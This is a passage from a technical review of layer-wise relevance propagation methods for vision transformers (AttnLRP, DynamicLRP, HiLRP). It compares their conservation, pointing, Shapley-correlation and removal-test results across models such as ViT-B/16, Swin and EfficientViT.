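Lee and Millan Arias tested ViT-B/16 on 1,000 images by replacing patches with blurred copies and measuring the area between the two removal curves. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and about zero for gradient × input. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP, producing 9.7 explanations per second compared with 6.0, but used more memory. Lee and Millan Arias give the dataset as ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, in their text but as CIFAR-10 in the table's caption, so it is unclear which images they used.

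The tie provides little evidence about AttnLRP's softmax rule, because DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in this test. DynamicLRP also used the γ-rule with γ = 130 in the convolutional layer that processes the patches, and with a γ that large the rule is practically the same as the z+ rule.

### Transformers that change resolution

ViT-B/16 keeps the same grid of patches throughout. Other vision transformers merge patches between stages or restrict attention to windows, and AttnLRP has no published rules for these steps. Nishankar and colleagues sort the steps into four types in HiLRP:

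| Type of operation | Example | Treatment of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Merging four patches into one | LRP-γ |
| Product of two signals | Attention weights times values | One factor fixed |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | Divisor or gate fixed |
| Rearrangement | Shifting windows | Relevance moves with the value |

They compared this with AttnLRP run without the missing rules, using 100 images per model. The table gives the total relevance at the pixels as a fraction of the logit, where 1 is exact. It also gives the pointing score, the share of images in which the most relevant pixel lies on the object.

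| Model | AttnLRP: total | AttnLRP: pointing | HiLRP: total | HiLRP: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

On four models, AttnLRP's relevance added up to zero, but its highest value usually fell on the object, so a pointing score can't reveal this failure. One cause is a normalisation layer that the software misses when it installs the LRP rules. The program reports no error, so HiLRP includes a check that stops the computation in this case.

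HiLRP's totals are also far from 1. Nishankar and colleagues prove that relevance is conserved for the tokens, apart from the effects of biases and stabilising constants, but using LRP-γ at the patches and in early convolutions changes the total before it reaches the pixels. Only 13% of the logit is left on EfficientViT-B1, so the pixel values rank the evidence but don't measure each pixel's share of the score.

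They also compared the heatmaps with estimated Shapley values for image segments. The table gives rank correlations over 50 images.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

HiLRP matched the Shapley values much more closely than the plain gradient did. Its lead over Grad-CAM was within the margin of error on the first two models and clear only on EfficientViT-B2.

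Another measure, faithfulness correlation, couldn't separate the methods, because their averages ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 while scores typically varied by 0.23 between images. Nishankar and colleagues explain that masking one region barely affects these robust models. The removal tests on ViT-B/16, which mask more and more of the image, did show large differences between the methods.

### Current practice and repeated results

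AttnLRP is the usual starting point for LRP on vision transformers in 2026. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) uses it to trace which tokens contribute to a feature, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) includes it in a benchmark of transformers and convolutional networks, with relevance flowing to queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues distribute the rules in a software library, LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), which HiLRP builds on. However, HiLRP and DynamicLRP's vision test both leave out the softmax rule and combine LRP-γ with the simpler treatment of attention.

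Researchers outside the Berlin group have replicated the main result. Lee and Millan Arias, at the University of Waterloo, used a gentler method of damaging the images and also found that AttnLRP did far better than gradient × input and integrated gradients on ViT-B/16. In the pointing test of Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP scored 0.78 on ViT-B and 0.84 on DeiT-B, compared with 0.65 and 0.54 for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad scored higher still, at 0.85 and 0.90, although it had done no better than a random order in the removal test of Achtibat and colleagues.

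The evidence for the softmax rule itself is weaker. When Nishankar and colleagues applied it, the heatmaps for ViT-B located objects better, but the conservation error more than doubled. In their comparison, the softmax rule kept 29% of the relevance, while treating the attention weights as fixed kept 82%.
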